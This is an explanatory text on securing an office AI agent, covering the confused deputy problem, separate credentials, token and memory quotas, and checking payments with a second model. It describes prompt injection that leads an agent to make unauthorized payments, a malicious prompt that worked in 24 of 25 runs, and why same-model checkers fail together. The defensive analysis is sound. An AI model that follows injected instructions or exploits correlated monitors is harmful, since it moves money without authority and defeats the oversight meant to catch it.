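Shared credentials create a problem that programmers recognised long before language models. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, could write to directories that ordinary users could not. Lecture slides on *The Confused Deputy* break the case into steps:

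1. The compiler had permission to update the system's billing file. Users did not.
2. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file.
3. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to that file. It could, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The permission check worked as designed, but it had no way to distinguish the compiler's own authority to record bills from the authority the user gave it to write debugging output. A confused deputy is a program that someone else induces to use its own authority on their behalf. The incident convinced Hardy that systems need capabilities. A capability identifies a resource and carries the permission to use it, so a user who has no capability for the billing file can't pass one to the compiler.

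The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The office agent fits this description because it has both the mailbox password and the bank login. A customer who emails the office may ask about delivery times but has no authority to move money. If the email leads the agent to make a payment, the payment passes the bank's check because the agent is allowed to pay suppliers. The bank can't see that the request came from a customer.

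Separate credentials remove part of this risk. The mail agent would hold a mailbox token that the bank doesn't accept, and the payment agent would need permission from the clerk limited to the task. The office could then cut off a compromised mail agent and still pay its suppliers. Anthropic's Cowork similarly keeps the user's credentials in the computer's own password store and gives the virtual machine a limited token for each session, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's login.

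The separation fails if an agent can use one credential to obtain the other. Many services send login codes and password-reset links by email. If the bank sends them to the shared inbox, any agent that reads the inbox may be able to get into the bank account. Reading mail would then be as high-stakes as making payments, under the rule that an action takes the level of what it can change. The codes should go to the clerk's phone.

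### Reserving tokens, processor time and memory

ARINC 653 time slots keep a runaway program from delaying the next partition. An agent's tasks also need protection from one another, and they compete for model tokens and service requests as well as processor time and computer memory.

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured Claude Code with two models over 144 runs of software engineering tasks. The agent program used a steady 185 MB of memory, but tool calls raised memory use to between 500 MB and 2 GB, often for only a second or two. In the most extreme run, memory use peaked at 4,060 MB and averaged 264 MB. Three runs of the same task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds. The agent also retried often, issuing the same test command at least three times in a row in 85% of the runs with one model and 97% with the other. The longest streak was 56.

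This variation makes it hard to estimate the worst-case execution time that mixed-criticality scheduling equations require. An operator can still set a budget and have ordinary code enforce it, as Vestal did for programs whose running time he couldn't trust.

Suppose the office buys 2 million tokens a day and has used 600,000 on mail by 13:00. The mail agent then gets stuck trying to open a damaged attachment and uses 50,000 tokens a minute, so the remaining 1.4 million run out in 28 minutes. At 15:00, the clerk asks for an urgent payment that needs 100,000 tokens, but the payment agent can't make any model calls until the next day.

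If the scaffold reserves 300,000 tokens for payments, mail stops at 13:22 instead of 13:28, which leaves the payment three times the tokens it needs. A separate limit of 100,000 tokens per email would stop the retries after two minutes and keep the rest of the mail service running.

A daily reserve doesn't guarantee that a payment finishes on time, because model providers may also limit tokens per minute. A task that needs $N$ tokens within $D$ minutes requires a reserved rate of at least

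$$r = \frac{N}{D}$$

Suppose the provider allows 60,000 tokens a minute and a stuck mail agent is using 50,000 of them. A payment task that needs 100,000 tokens will then take at least 10 minutes. If the payment has to finish within 4 minutes, the scaffold must reserve 25,000 tokens a minute for payments and limit mail to 35,000.

Most of that reserve would go unused, since the office makes few payments. The scaffold could let the mail task use it when no payment is waiting, much as adaptive mixed criticality lets less critical tasks use the processor during normal operation. A new payment might then have to wait for the next minute's allowance. The mail task should never use the daily reserve, because those tokens aren't replaced until the next day.

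Quotas help only if the payment can start. In a single agent loop, the payment would wait until the agent finished with the damaged attachment, even if there were tokens left, so payments need a separate session. The scaffold also has to count tokens at the same level as the provider, because two agents in separate sandboxes still share a limit that covers the whole account. Starting more subagents shouldn't increase the allowance, and Agent libOS accounts for resources through the tree of parent and child agents.

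Zheng and colleagues also tested a controller that shares a computer's memory by priority, slowing low-priority sessions when a high-priority one runs short. They replayed the recorded memory use of three agent sessions, one with high priority and two with low, at 50 times the original speed. Together the sessions needed about 1,233 MB but had only 1,100 MB. Without the controller, the operating system killed one of the low-priority sessions. With it, all three finished, and the high-priority session had 2.8% overhead. In a second test with 1,300 MB, the controller cut the high-priority session's 95th-percentile wait for memory from 71 to 50 milliseconds.

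Slowing a session is much better than killing it, because a killed agent loses its context and may take a different route when restarted. This approach resembles the gentler ways of degrading LO tasks. However, Zheng and colleagues tested only three replayed sessions and offer no proof that a high-priority session will finish on time. An operator could set quotas for individual tools using measurements like those in *PeakBench* (2026), which describes running each tool on several inputs and recording its processor, memory, GPU, network and disk use.

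### Two instances of one model

The office might have a second instance of the payment agent's model check every payment. Two instances have separate contexts but the same weights, so an input that misleads one will probably mislead the other.

Let $p(x)$ be the chance that the model fails on input $x$. If both instances receive the same input and differ only in their random choices, the chance that both fail, averaged over all inputs, is

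$$E[p(X)^2] = E[p(X)]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p(X))$$

The first term on the right is the chance that two unrelated checks with the same average failure rate would both fail. The second term grows when failures are concentrated on particular inputs. Suppose the model fails 96% of the time on 1% of inputs and never on the rest, so each instance fails on 0.96% of inputs overall. Two unrelated checks with that failure rate would both fail about once in 10,900 inputs, but two instances of this model would both fail about once in 109.

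Some failures do depend this strongly on the input. In Anthropic's internal security exercise, a single malicious prompt worked in 24 of 25 runs. At that rate, two instances that both received the prompt would both follow it about 92% of the time. Attackers look for such inputs, so the average failure rate is a poor predictor of how a second instance would perform against them.

A different model makes a better checker, but it may still fail on the same inputs as the model it checks. Yang and colleagues tuned their planted texts against GPT-5.6 Luna and found that the texts also strongly affected three other models, two of them from other developers.

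Giving the checker a different input helps more. Claude Code's auto mode does this by hiding tool results from its reviewing model. Similarly, a payment checker could receive the clerk's request, the payee list and the proposed payment, but not the invoice.
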